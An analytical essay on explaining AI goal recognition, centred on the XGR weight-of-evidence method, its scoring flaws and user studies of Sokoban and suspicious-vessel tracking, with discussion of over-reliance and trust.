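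Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith address a related problem in *Explaining the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* and its later version, *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*. A plan is valid if the conditions it depends on hold. Agents can have false beliefs about those conditions, so they can disagree about whether a plan will work, as the driver and the observer do about the route over the bridge. A program's explanation should depend on whose belief is wrong and who is listening. It should tell the driver that the bridge is out, and the observer that the driver doesn't know this.

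The form of the correction also matters. Kumar and colleagues built displays that show each action in a plan with its preconditions and effects, using color to mark the ones the user has wrong or has left out. In their user study, people on average understood both types of explanation better from the displays than from text. For a mistaken driver, a program might draw the route the driver seems to have in mind and mark the missing bridge on it. This could be easier to understand than a sentence about one person's belief about another's belief.

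### How people recognize goals

All these remedies except the landmark method still assume that actors try to act efficiently, given what they believe. People may not rely on this assumption as much as the algorithms do, even when they see everything the actor sees. Treger and Kaminka (2022), in *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, reanalyzed an experiment by Berkovitz and Parush in which 30 people watched a robot arm move toward one of two objects. Participants were asked to press a key as soon as they knew which object the arm was heading for. Each saw the same 14 paths in random order, seven to each object, ranging from a straight line to a wide curve.

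Participants tended to respond fastest to the path that stayed farthest from the other object. For one object this was the straight line, but for the other it was the least efficient path in the experiment. They were slowest when a path partly overlapped with paths to the other object, although they saw only one path at a time.

Treger and Kaminka ran several recognizers on a simulation of the same movements and noted when each one settled on the correct object. Mirroring, Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method and a third cost-based method all settled at the same points. Those points accounted for 39 percent of the variation in average human response times across the 14 paths, but this came mostly from one of the two objects. For the other, the algorithms always settled quickly while human times varied, and the points accounted for 9 percent of the variation.

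They then built a hybrid recognizer with a library of known paths. It compares the observed movement with each path, gives a perfect score for a match, and otherwise scores a route that joins the nearest known path and continues from there. If no known path is nearby, it works like Mirroring. The hybrid accounted for 69 percent of the variation in human response times, and 80 percent when the path being observed was left out of its library.

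Treger and Kaminka suggest that participants learned the unusual paths as the experiment went on and came to expect them. The hybrid had an advantage because its library contained paths from the experiment, information the other methods lacked. The averages also can't show whether people changed during the session. Comparing each person's early and late responses would test more directly whether they had built up a library.

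If the suggestion is right, an observer's world model needs to include how actors usually behave as well as what the world is like. This fits the StarCraft experts, who recognized plans by comparing them with standard openings and had trouble when AlphaStar departed from those openings. It also means a recognizer and a person can agree on a goal for different reasons. Mirroring might rank an object highest because the arm has wasted little movement on the way there, while a person picks it because the arm swung wide in the same way a minute ago.

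Recent work has begun to relax the assumption of efficiency. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2025) presents a method for changing an environment so that actors' goals become apparent sooner, even when they behave inefficiently. In experiments, the redesigned environments made human participants' goals efficient to recognize. An observer who can change the environment may find that easier than modeling the actor's mistakes. For example, a sign at the last junction before the bridge would give the driver and the observer the same information about the route.

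People may also divide up behavior differently from a planner. Zhang (2026) notes that someone cooking with a partner usually thinks in terms of activities such as "preparing dessert" or "making soup" rather than tracking each small action, and argues that recognition algorithms should use this kind of structure too. If a program explains its prediction by citing the moment the partner picked up a whisk, the evidence may be right, but "she's started on the dessert" is closer to how the listener sees the scene.

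## How can a program choose which observation to point to?

A goal recognizer may observe hundreds of actions, but a useful explanation cites only one or two. XGR, a program by Alshehri and colleagues, chooses them by weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly an observation favors one goal over another.

### Weight of evidence

The measure follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after some evidence e:

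P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) ÷ P(e)

Here P(h) is the probability of h before the evidence, and P(e | h) is how likely the evidence would be if h were true. Dividing this equation by the same equation for a rival hypothesis h′ removes P(e):

P(h | e) ÷ P(h′ | e) = [P(e | h) ÷ P(e | h′)] × [P(h) ÷ P(h′)]

The odds after the evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by the factor in the first pair of square brackets. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of that factor:

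woe(h/h′ : e) = log [P(e | h) ÷ P(e | h′)]

= log [P(h | e) ÷ P(h′ | e)] − log [P(h) ÷ P(h′)]

A positive weight supports h, a negative one supports h′, and zero supports neither. Suppose that 60 percent of drivers going to the supermarket signal right at a junction, compared with 20 percent of those going to the park. A right signal then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.10 (this and all figures below use natural logarithms). An observer who had thought the two goals equally likely should now give the supermarket a probability of 75 percent.

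Because these weights are logarithms, the weights of successive observations can be added, as long as each is calculated given the observations before it. For example, a driver who signals right and then turns right gives little new evidence by turning, since nearly everyone who signals also turns.

Alshehri and colleagues take the measure from the statistician I. J. Good, who surveyed it in 1985, and from later work that used it to explain machine-learning classifiers. The measure suits "why" questions because it always compares a hypothesis with a rival.

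Recognizers such as Mirroring output the probability of each goal given the observations, so XGR needs the second form of the formula. If all goals were equally likely beforehand, the last term is log 1, or zero, and the weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the two current probabilities. XGR uses this shortcut, which fails when some goals are more likely than others from the start. If 80 percent of cars go to the supermarket and 20 percent to the park, the log ratio is already 1.39 before the car moves, and the shortcut would attribute that to the car's first action. Alshehri and colleagues give the full formula for such cases in an appendix.

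### The XGR algorithm

XGR needs the sequence of observed actions, the predicted goal or goals, the counterfactual goals, and the recognizer's probabilities after every observation. It then works as follows, with O_i standing for all the observations up to and including o_i:

1. After each observation, it pairs every predicted goal g with every counterfactual goal g′ and computes the score log [P(g | O_i) ÷ P(g′ | O_i)].
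2. To answer "why g?", it picks the observation with the highest score. This is the formal version of the observational marker.
3. To answer "why not g′?", it picks the observation with the lowest score, the counterfactual observational marker.
4. It goes back to the state just before the counterfactual marker and calls a planner to find a route from there to g′. The first step of that route is the counterfactual action, meaning what the actor would have done if it had been pursuing g′.
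5. It puts the results into sentences using a template.

If several observations tie, XGR includes them all.

Alshehri and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a grid of 45 cells, nine to a row, with three possible goals. The agent starts at cell 19, moves right seven times to cell 26 and then moves up to cell 17. (The 2025 paper numbers these moves differently in its table and its text. Counting from the starting cell, as the 2023 paper does, the move from 23 to 24 is the fifth.)

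| Observation | Move | Score, g2 against g1 | Score, g2 against g3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to o4 | Right, from 19 to 23 | All goals tied | All goals tied |
| o5 | Right, from 23 to 24 | 0.28 | Tied |
| o6 | Right, from 24 to 25 | 0.51 | Tied |
| o7 | Right, from 25 to 26 | 0.69 | Tied |
| o8 | Up, from 26 to 17 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

The first four moves lie on a shortest route to every goal. From the fifth move on, the agent gets farther from g1. The scores against g1 match Mirroring's cost ratio if g1 is six moves from the start and each of the last four moves adds two moves to the total trip there. In that case, the scores would be the logarithms of 8/6, 10/6, 12/6 and 14/6, which are 0.29, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.85. Only the last move distinguishes g2 from g3.

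XGR's answers, slightly reworded, are:

- **Why g2?** Because the agent moved up from cell 26 to cell 17.
- **Why not g1?** Because it moved right from cell 23 to cell 24. An agent heading for g1 would have gone up to cell 14.
- **Why not g3?** Because it moved up from cell 26 to cell 17. An agent heading for g3 would have gone right to cell 27.

A counterfactual action can fit one goal better without ruling out another. Moving right would have fitted g3 better, but Alshehri and colleagues note that an agent could also reach g2 by going right to cell 27, then up twice and left, although that takes longer.

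### Total evidence and added evidence

The score after o8 uses probabilities that reflect all eight moves, so it measures the total evidence so far rather than what o8 contributed. Alshehri and colleagues, however, present the score as the relative importance of each observation.

The discrepancy comes from the shortcut about equal starting probabilities. For an observation that follows others, the term to subtract is the log ratio just before that observation. This is zero for the first move, but it stops being zero as soon as any move favors one goal over another. Keeping the term gives the weight that each observation adds:

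added weight of o_i = score after o_i − score after o_(i−1)

In the grid example, o5 adds 0.28 to the weight against g1, o6 adds 0.23, o7 adds 0.18 and o8 adds 0.16. Alshehri and colleagues don't give these figures, which come from subtracting each of their published scores from the next. XGR's rule picks o8 as the best evidence for g2 over g1, although o8 adds the least. A rule based on added weight would pick o5, where the agent passed the turning for g1.

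The move up to cell 17 is still a good answer to "why g2 rather than g3?", because it provides all the evidence for g2 over g3. But XGR chooses it because the latest step scores highest as long as the actor stays on course for the predicted goal and keeps moving away from a rival. If the agent had stopped after o7, XGR would have cited the move from 25 to 26, and if it had stopped after o6, the move from 24 to 25.

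The same thing happens in the car example. Alshehri and colleagues explain the supermarket prediction by saying that the car moved forward at o6, the last observation. In this example, the supermarket's scores are computed against all other goals together, and they are 0.22, 0.26, 0.51 and 0.64 after the third to sixth moves. The fifth move adds the most (0.25) and puts the supermarket alone in the lead. If the car drove ten more blocks in the same direction, XGR's answer would change with every block, although the passenger would have learned little since the turn-off.

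This matters for someone watching live, who has probably just seen the latest step and is more likely to have missed an earlier one. The StarCraft players who overlooked new bases during fights would have learned little from an explanation that cited the most recent attack.

### When the "why not" answer goes wrong

The lowest-score rule usually works better. When an actor moves steadily away from a rival goal, the first move that put the rival behind has the lowest score, and that is often the natural place to say the routes parted. But the rule can fail badly when the actor hesitates.

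Suppose a street runs east and west, with one goal ten blocks away in each direction. A car drives two blocks east, one block back west, and two blocks east again. The table applies Mirroring's cost ratio to this example. Both goals are the same distance from the start, so the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the west trip's length to the east trip's.

| Move | Shortest trip east including the moves so far | Shortest trip west including the moves so far | Score, east against west |
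|---|---|---|---|
| East | 10 | 12 | 0.18 |
| East | 10 | 14 | 0.34 |
| West | 12 | 14 | 0.15 |
| East | 12 | 16 | 0.29 |
| East | 12 | 18 | 0.41 |

The recognizer predicts the east goal throughout. If someone asks "why not the west goal?", XGR cites the move with the lowest score, 0.15, which is the only move the car made toward the west goal. It then calls the planner from the position just before that move, and the first step toward the west goal is west. The full answer would be that the car moved west, and that it would have moved west if it had been going to the west goal.

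In a 2025 paper on a later version of the program, Alshehri and colleagues partly correct the rule. Because evidence against a goal accumulates over time, the lowest score isn't necessarily the best evidence against it, so they look for the largest drop in the goal's score instead. In the street example, this picks the first move east. Their printed formula assigns each drop to the observation before the one that caused it, though their own example assigns the drops correctly. They defend the lowest-score rule for the original program because its list contains only positive scores, but all five scores in the street example are also positive and the rule still picks the wrong move.

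For evidence in favor of a goal, they keep the highest total score, although this evidence accumulates in the same way. In *Goal Recognition via Variational Causality*, Wen and Amado (2025) describe the original method as measuring the strength of "a particular observation". That description fits the weight an observation adds, but not the published score. Da Silva Ferreira and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each observation by how much it changes the probability.

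Switching to added weight would still leave some choices unclear. In the grid example, o5 to o8 each make a trip to g1 two moves longer, so o5 is not obviously stronger evidence than o8. Mirroring gives o5 more weight because two extra moves are a larger share of a short trip than of a long one. Under a rule based on the number of wasted moves, such as the one in GOFI, the four moves would tie, and the program would need another way to choose among them. It might be best to point to the whole run of moves ("it went straight past the turning for g1 and kept going").

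Choosing the observation that adds the most weight to a goal also removes most of the difference between "why" and "why not". With only two goals, the observation that adds the most weight to one also takes the most from the other, so both questions get the same answer. XGR gives different answers largely because it uses the latest step for one question and the earliest for the other.

### The test against people

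To test whether XGR picks the actions that people would pick, Alshehri and colleagues compared its choices with those of the three graduate students who annotated 15 Sokoban clips, five from each version of the game. The students watched a clip that stopped partway and then saw which goals Mirroring had and had not predicted. For each question, they marked the one or two most important actions in the clip. For "why not", they also proposed an action that would have signaled a move toward the other goal. The researchers combined the students' answers by majority vote.

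| What XGR chose | Clips with full agreement |
|---|---|
| Observation for "why" | 11 of 15 |
| Observation for "why not" | 14 of 15 |
| Counterfactual action | 11 of 15 |

In the four clips without full agreement on the counterfactual action, XGR matched between a third and two-thirds of the actions. The published figures for all 15 clips average 86 percent agreement, although the table lists a mean of 89 percent.

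With only 15 clips, agreement on 11 is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 48 to 89 percent. The annotators were also lay observers of a simple game, so the test doesn't show which actions an expert would choose.

A more basic problem is that the test can't distinguish a good measure of evidence from a preference for recent moves. Alshehri and colleagues publish XGR's full ranking for one clip with eight moves. For "why", the ranking runs backward from o8 to o2, and for "why not" it runs forward from o2 to o8, apart from a tie in the middle. The first move is unranked. In that clip, a program could have given the same answers without computing any probabilities by always citing the last move for "why" and the first informative move for "why not". The researchers didn't compare XGR with such a program, so some of the agreement may reflect annotators choosing the latest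 move.

In that same clip, the annotators used the player's second move, o2, both for the predicted goal and against the others. XGR agreed with them about "why not", but this is one of the four clips in which it disagreed with them about "why". For "why", the annotators marked o2 and o7, while XGR chose o8, which suggested that the player was heading for the right-hand side of the boxes, where it had to stand to push them to the predicted spots.

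The difference between total and added evidence may explain why the annotators chose o2 for both questions. In the grid example, the first move that separates the goals adds the most weight. If o2 also added the most weight in the Sokoban clip, a rule based on added weight would have chosen it both times. The published ranks don't include the weights, so only the original data could confirm this.

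In a follow-up, the researchers showed the annotators the clips they had disagreed on, with XGR's explanations alongside their own. All three preferred XGR's. This is some evidence that people accept a late move as an answer to "why" even when they wouldn't have chosen it themselves. But XGR's set gave a different move for each question, which may have made it seem more informative than a set that used o2 twice. Asking about each answer separately would have shown whether people preferred o8 itself.

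### Running cost

XGR adds little to the running time of goal recognition. Alshehri and colleagues ran it with Mirroring on eight standard sets of problems and measured the average time per problem.

| Domain | Mirroring and XGR together (seconds) | XGR alone (seconds) | Time added by XGR | Share of XGR's time spent planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.14 | 0.014 | 11% | 74% |
| Campus | 0.21 | 0.019 | 10% | 87% |
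| Intrusion | 0.69 | 0.215 | 45% | 70% |
| Satellite | 16.76 | 1.794 | 12% | 99% |
| Ferry | 71.22 | 6.276 | 10% | 100% |
| Miconic | 109.12 | 1.636 | 2% | 99% |
| Rovers | 135.23 | 3.710 | 3% | 100% |
| Zeno-Travel | 221.77 | 8.856 | 4% | 100% |

The paper's text gives the increase as 0.2 to 45 percent, but the lowest figure in its table is 1.5 percent, for Miconic. The largest percentage increase is for Intrusion, where it is only a fifth of a second.

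XGR spends most of its time planning counterfactual actions. Computing the scores and choosing the markers takes less than a tenth of a second in every domain. A program could therefore answer "why" as soon as the recognizer finishes, and call the planner only if the person then asks "why not". In the harder domains, the recognizer is too slow for live explanation, taking more than three minutes on an average Zeno-Travel problem.

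### Errors inherited from the recognizer

XGR uses the recognizer's probabilities unchanged, so any quirk in them can end up in the explanation. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found quirks that appear when an actor wastes steps, both in the cost ratio that Mirroring uses and in Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula.

The cost ratio doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. Its designers chose it because, of three candidate formulas, it best matched human performance. The logarithm of the ratio of two such scores is therefore a weight of evidence only if the scores behave like real probabilities, and sometimes they don't. Masters and Sardina simulated an agent that walked in a loop back to its starting point, which gave an observer no reason to favor any goal. Yet the probabilities of the three goals changed from 0.33 each to 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31,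 and after another loop to 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30.

The goal that gained was the most distant one. A detour adds the same number of steps to every possible trip. Those steps are a smaller share of a long trip than of a short one, so the ratio for the distant goal falls most slowly. Masters and Sardina prove that with enough wasted steps of this kind, a more distant goal always overtakes a nearer one.

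Applied to these probabilities, XGR would give the most distant goal a score of 0.15 against the nearest after the first loop and 0.20 after the second. It would then explain the choice of that goal by pointing to the agent's return to its starting point. The recognizer's slight preference for the goal results only from the arithmetic, but the explanation would present the return as a reason for it. A rule based on added weight would have the same problem.

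Ramírez and Geffner's formula has a different fault. In another simulation, the agent walked straight toward one goal until it reached a certain cell, then kept circling back to that cell. With one setting of the formula, the goal's probability rose from 0.42 on the first visit to 0.47 on the second and 0.48 on the tenth, even though the agent's behavior was making less sense. XGR would score the latest return highest, so it would cite the circling as the best evidence for the goal. Added weight would help here, because the agent's first arrival at the cell contributed more than any of the loops.

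Masters and Sardina propose a formula whose predictions become less confident as behavior becomes more wasteful. It uses the highest cost ratio of any goal, taken before the ratios are scaled to add up to one. This number is 1 if the actor is on an efficient route to at least one goal, and falls when the actor's moves are wasteful for all of them. The lower it is, the closer together the goals' probabilities become. In the circling example, the leading goal's probability drops from 0.98 on the first visit to 0.58 on the second and 0.34, almost a tie, on the tenth. With this formula, XGR would cite the first arrival under either rule.

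The best ratio would also be useful in the explanation itself, because the scaled probabilities that XGR receives can hide moves that were wasteful for every goal. A program that had the ratio could begin by warning that the actor's behavior doesn't fit any of the listed goals well. A coast guard officer might find that warning more useful than the strongest piece of weak evidence for one goal.

### Recognizers that people can read from the inside

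Some recognizers allow a more direct explanation. GRIT, which Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues introduced in 2021 for self-driving cars, uses decision trees learned from recorded trajectories to predict where other vehicles are going. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, until the last one gives a result. A hypothetical tree might check whether the car is in the turning lane and then whether it has slowed below 20 miles an hour. The questions and answers that led to a prediction record how the recognizer reached it.

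Such a record can also reveal bad reasons. If a tree relied on some coincidence in its training data, an engineer could see which question caused the problem. XGR could only report which action came before a change in the probabilities. But Alshehri and colleagues point out that methods like this work for only one kind of recognizer, and da Silva Ferreira and colleagues think they make sense in high-stakes settings such as driving but may not be feasible everywhere.

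Even when the whole path can be read, a program still has to choose which part of it to mention. A car may pass five tests on the way to a prediction, four of which it would have passed whatever its goal. The program could use weight of evidence here too, by computing how much each answer shifted the odds between the two goals in question and citing the answer that shifted them most. The explanation would then be selective but still describe the recognizer's actual computation.

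### Language models

XGR's approach needs only a probability for each goal after each observation, so it could also be used to check the reasons that language models give after making a prediction, such as those in the tests by Gusmão and colleagues. A researcher could give the model the observations one at a time, record its probability for each goal after each one, and find out which observation changed the probabilities most. If the model cited a different observation as its reason, the researcher would have grounds to doubt that reason. The researcher would have to repeat each step several times, because a language model's probabilities can vary from one run to the next.

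Language models could also help with wording. XGR and the program of da Silva Ferreira and colleagues both fill in templates, so XGR produces sentences like "Because the agent has moved up from cell 26 to cell 17." Readers must then work out why the move matters. A language model could turn this into "It turned up toward g2 when it could have carried on to g3", which includes the purpose that people in the driving study seemed to value. However, the model might add a plausible reason that the program didn't supply, such as what the driver wants to buy. To limit this, the program could choose the observation and the counterfactual action, use the model only for phrasing, and reject any sentence that mentions other evidence.

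### Explanations in terms of subgoals

All of XGR's markers are single actions, but experts often group several actions together. The shoutcaster who mentioned "a really quick third" meant a third base, which a player can build only after saving up resources and sending a worker to the site. A recognizer that represents only individual actions can't point to the base as a whole.

The recognizer in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, by Zhang, Ip and colleagues, does represent such units. It uses a Hierarchical Task Network, which describes how large tasks break down into smaller ones and eventually into single actions. Making soup, for example, can consist of picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking. An earlier recognizer of this type, by Höller and colleagues, could only accept or reject each goal, so it would reject soup altogether if the cook picked up a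 plate that no soup recipe called for. The new recognizer gives each goal a probability and can tolerate a stray action.

The recognizer uses a model of how a goal produces observations. The actor chooses a way to break down the task, and is more likely to choose one that takes less effort, then carries out the actions in any order the task allows. The observer sees some or all of the actions carried out so far. To estimate how well these observations fit a goal, the recognizer finds the most probable way of achieving the goal that includes the observed actions, and divides its probability by that of the most probable way of achieving the goal overall. A goal scores well if an actor pursuing it could produce the observed actions without doing anything unusual. The method recognized goals better than the earlier recognizer on two sets of benchmark problems.

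This estimate serves as P(e | h), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, so a program could calculate weight of evidence directly from its definition. Mirroring's cost ratio does not provide this probability.

A program could also use the hierarchy to decide how much behavior each piece of evidence covers. Weights can be added, so the weight of a subtask is the total weight of its actions. In the grid example, the three moves past the turning for g1 have a combined weight of 0.69, out of a total of 0.85. "It went past the turning for g1" therefore covers about four-fifths of the evidence against g1, compared with a third for the single strongest move. Similarly, a program could add up the weights of chopping the onion, filling the pot and lighting the stove, and explain its prediction by saying that the cook has started the soup.

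An expert who knows what starting a soup involves could understand all that evidence from one phrase. A lay observer might also need to hear about the onion and the pot, which the program could mention by moving one level down the hierarchy. Someone would first have to write that hierarchy, and if it divided the task differently from the way experts do, its subgoals would sound no more natural to them than cell numbers. Zhang and colleagues tested recognition, not explanation, so their results don't show which level either kind of observer would prefer.

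## Do these explanations help the people who receive them?

XGR often picks the same moves that people pick, but that doesn't show that its explanations help anyone. Alshehri and colleagues tested whether they help in two further user studies, one with Sokoban and one with suspicious vessels. In the abstract of their 2025 paper, they conclude that XGR "significantly enhances user understanding, trust, and decision-making". The results support some parts of that conclusion better than others.

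### Predicting a Sokoban player's goal

The Sokoban study had 65 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. After some training, each watched six 10-second clips of a player pushing boxes and saw which goals Mirroring predicted. 32 of them also saw answers to "why" and "why not" on an annotated picture of the clip's last frame, while the other 33 got no explanation. All 65 participants then predicted the player's goal, gaining a point for a correct answer and losing one for a wrong one.

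People who received explanations scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.03). If explanations had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 3 percent of the time. Alshehri and colleagues use the score as a stand-in for understanding, but the recognizer's prediction was on the screen, so people could score well by copying it. If the prediction was usually right, an explanation that merely persuaded people to accept it would have raised their scores. The researchers don't report how many of the six predictions were right. Comparing the groups on clips where the recognizer was wrong would separate understanding from copying.

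Participants also rated their trust in the recognizer. Those who received explanations rated it significantly more reliable (p = 0.03) and safe (p = 0.02), but the differences for "confident" (p = 0.10) and "predictable" (p = 0.18) could easily be due to chance. Alshehri and colleagues call these two "marginally significant" and accept their hypothesis that better understanding fosters trust. Testing four ratings also makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. The team corrected for this in the vessel study using Holm's method. Here, that method would require the smallest of the four p-values to be 0.0125 or less, so none of the differences would count as significant. But the sample was only large enough to detect a fairly large effect, so the study could have missed a modest one.

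Even a clear rise in trust would not show that understanding caused it, since the explanations could have raised trust directly.

The published versions of this study don't match. In the 2023 paper, Alshehri and colleagues reported 60 participants and a p-value of 0.05 for the prediction scores, but the published abstract gives 40 participants. The average satisfaction ratings in the 2023 and 2025 versions are identical to two decimal places, although the number of participants changed. The team may have added people and forgotten to update the ratings table.

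The study compared XGR's explanations only with giving no explanation, because the team knew of no other method for explaining goal recognition. The group with explanations therefore had an extra picture to study, which may have helped them remember a short clip. A control group could have received the same picture with a randomly chosen move marked on it. If that picture had helped as much, the benefit would have had little to do with weight of evidence.

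### Judging suspicious vessels

In the second study, 280 people recruited through the online research platform Prolific did a job normally done in a Coast Guard control center. They looked at eight still images of a simulated tracking display. Each showed the path of a vessel heading for one of three ports, and one image included a second vessel. Some areas of the sea were closed to fishing, and in others vessels had to report their position and activities. A vessel fishing illegally might enter a closed area, steer around a reporting area or switch off its signal, but bad weather or weak coverage could also interrupt a signal.

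Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely the vessel was to be heading for each port and how necessary it was to intercept it. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups.

| Group | What participants saw besides the display | People |
|---|---|---|
| No recognizer | Nothing | 70 |
| Recognizer alone | The recognizer's probabilities | 69 |
| Markers | The probabilities, and the observations that best supported or opposed a goal | 72 |
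| Markers and counterfactuals | All of this, and what the vessel would have done if it had been pursuing another goal | 69 |

To measure accuracy, Alshehri and colleagues used the Brier score, which compares the probabilities a person gives with what turns out to be true:

Brier score = sum over all options of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the person assigns to an option, and y is 1 for the true option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. The table applies the formula to the earlier car example, with invented answers from four passengers.

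| Supermarket, gas station, park | Score if the car goes to the supermarket | Score if it goes to the gas station |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 2 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| 43%, 36%, 21% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Confidence pays off when it is justified and costs a lot when it is not, so people do best on average by giving the probabilities they really believe. (Alshehri and colleagues give the maximum as 1, and their 2024 preprint in one place describes 0 as the worst score. With the formula they print, 0 is perfect and the worst possible score is 2.)

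### Accuracy and time

When participants judged where the vessel was going, those who saw the recognizer's output without an explanation did worse than those with no help (p = 0.002). Those who also saw an explanation with both markers and counterfactuals did better than those who saw the output alone (p < 0.001), but the improvement over no help was not statistically significant (p = 0.1).

Alshehri and colleagues conclude that the full explanations lead to more accurate decisions. That holds for an organization that already uses a recognizer and is deciding whether to add explanations. For an organization that has no recognizer, the study gives only weak evidence that adopting one with explanations would improve on current practice. The explanations may mostly have offset a loss of accuracy that the recognizer itself caused.

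The researchers attribute that damage to people trusting the output too much. The probabilities themselves could also have contributed. In the third row of the table, the passenger copies Mirroring's probabilities for the car after it passed the gas station turn-off. The ranking is right, but the passenger scores 0.50, far worse than the 0.06 of a passenger who relied on common sense and said 80 percent. If the vessel recognizer's probabilities were often this cautious, people could have lost accuracy by copying them even when its top choice was correct.

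The four groups scored almost the same on whether to send the Coast Guard (p = 0.98), so neither the recognizer nor the explanations made a detectable difference.

Both groups that received explanations were also slower than both groups that did not (p < 0.001). Slower answers tended to be slightly more accurate, and Alshehri and colleagues infer that people need enough time to process the information. But even at the strongest correlation, −0.18, time accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in scores, and careful people may simply be both slower and more accurate.

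The margins of error for these correlations imply that the researchers treated about 560 answers per group as independent, although they came from about 70 people. If the researchers also did this in the main comparisons, the evidence for the differences between groups is weaker than the p-values suggest.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A person can misuse a recognizer by following it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or by rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). Alshehri and colleagues measured these separately:

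Over-reliance = wrong human decisions when the recognizer was wrong ÷ all wrong recognizer predictions

Under-reliance = wrong human decisions when the recognizer was right ÷ all correct recognizer predictions

For example, suppose the recognizer is wrong about four vessels and right about four others. Someone who misjudges three of the vessels it got wrong and one of those it got right has an over-reliance of 75 percent and an under-reliance of 25 percent.

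The over-reliance formula is slightly too broad when there are more than two options. If a vessel is going to port 2, the recognizer predicts port 1 and the participant picks port 3, the formula counts this as over-reliance even though the participant rejected the prediction. Calculating the same figure for the group with no recognizer would have shown how often people got those vessels wrong without advice.

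The table shows the results for the vessel's destination, along with the trust ratings.

| Comparison | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Trust ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers, compared with the recognizer alone | Higher (p = 0.02) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Markers and counterfactuals, compared with markers | Lower (p = 0.03) | Lower (p < 0.001) | Higher on three of four |
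| Markers and counterfactuals, compared with the recognizer alone | No significant difference | Lower (p < 0.001) | Higher on all four |

Showing people only the best evidence for a prediction made them worse at resisting wrong predictions. Adding counterfactuals reversed this effect. Compared with people who got no explanation, those who got both were clearly more likely to accept correct predictions, but the study doesn't show that they were better at resisting wrong ones.

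Counterfactuals may have helped by giving people something to check. It is easy to accept "It lost its signal near a closed area" without checking, but a claim that a vessel bound for port 3 would have turned north gives people a reason to look at the map. At least one participant in this group caught an error. The recognizer had given a 100 percent probability that a vessel had entered a prohibited area, and the participant pointed out that the vessel was avoiding it.

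*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar imbalance with other kinds of AI advice. Explanations improved people's overall use of advice by two to four percentage points. But people correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Trust and satisfaction

More trust in a recognizer is an improvement only if the recognizer is accurate enough to justify it. A person with warranted trust would rely on it for vessels whose goals it usually identifies correctly and doubt it for the others. The trust ratings can't measure this, because participants rated the system as a whole, in one set of ratings at the end.

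The ratings also didn't match what people did. Participants who saw markers made more errors on the recognizer's wrong predictions than those who saw the recognizer alone, but reported about the same trust. Participants who saw both markers and counterfactuals made fewer of these errors than the markers-only group, but reported more trust. A designer who used trust ratings to judge over-reliance would have been misled in this study.

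Satisfaction ratings were no better as a guide. Participants rated, out of 100, how well the explanations helped them understand and how satisfying, detailed and complete they were.

| Rating | Markers | Markers and counterfactuals | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 69.2 | 73.6 | 0.20 |
| Satisfying | 65.8 | 69.6 | 0.31 |
| Sufficient detail | 67.3 | 71.0 | 0.34 |
| Complete | 64.2 | 67.5 | 0.24 |

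The counterfactual version did slightly better on every rating, though none of the differences was significant. Alshehri and colleagues say in their discussion that users preferred counterfactual explanations, but each participant saw only one version and so could not state a preference. Someone choosing between the versions by these ratings might have dropped the counterfactuals to save space and lost the part of the explanation that reduced both kinds of error.

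Conversely, people can like an explanation that does little for their decisions. In a separate study of goal recognition, da Silva Ferreira and colleagues found that people preferred explanations that pointed out flaws in a prediction, yet still stuck with the wrong predictions. The researchers question evaluations that rely only on people's opinions of explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise reports that explanations written by language models increased reliance on AI predictions without making decisions more accurate. People who saw only the predictions were already fairly good at relying more on the correct ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

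### Why the Coast Guard decision did not improve

Alshehri and colleagues regard their findings on sending the Coast Guard as inconclusive and offer several possible reasons. Participants had to combine evidence about closed areas, reporting areas and lost signals, which may have overloaded them. People weigh the effort of using a decision aid against its benefits, so they may have stopped checking its output carefully. Some finished very quickly, which suggests they weren't engaged. The explanations also may not have suited the decision. The researchers add that checking the recognizer may have taken so much effort that people would have worked more efficiently without it.

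The recognizer alone gave people much less to read and didn't help either, so overload from reading can't be the only reason the explanations didn't help. The task may have been too hard, but that should have affected everyone who tried to use the tool.

XGR explains why one goal is more likely than another, but deciding whether to send a ship also requires combining several suspected intentions and judging how much suspicion justifies the trip. One participant who saw only the recognizer's output used a rule for this, writing that interception was best because "the intention to hide was above 50 percent". People can't judge from a marker or a counterfactual action whether that is a good rule.

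A follow-up study could ask participants first to estimate the probability that the vessel is fishing illegally and then to decide whether to intercept it. If explanations improved the estimates but not the decisions, they would be helping people recognize the vessel's goal, and people would need separate help deciding how to respond. If neither improved, the problem would lie in the explanations or in the difficulty of the evidence.

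### Crowdworkers in an expert's job

The participants first trained on three scenarios. The researchers had selected participants by country, native language and approval rating, not by knowledge of ships, so most were probably lay observers with little basis for judging whether a 30-minute loss of signal was unusual. An officer who knows that coverage is poor along a certain stretch of coast would give the same loss of signal much less weight. The officer might resist wrong predictions more easily than the crowdworkers did, and might also gain less from explanations of correct ones.

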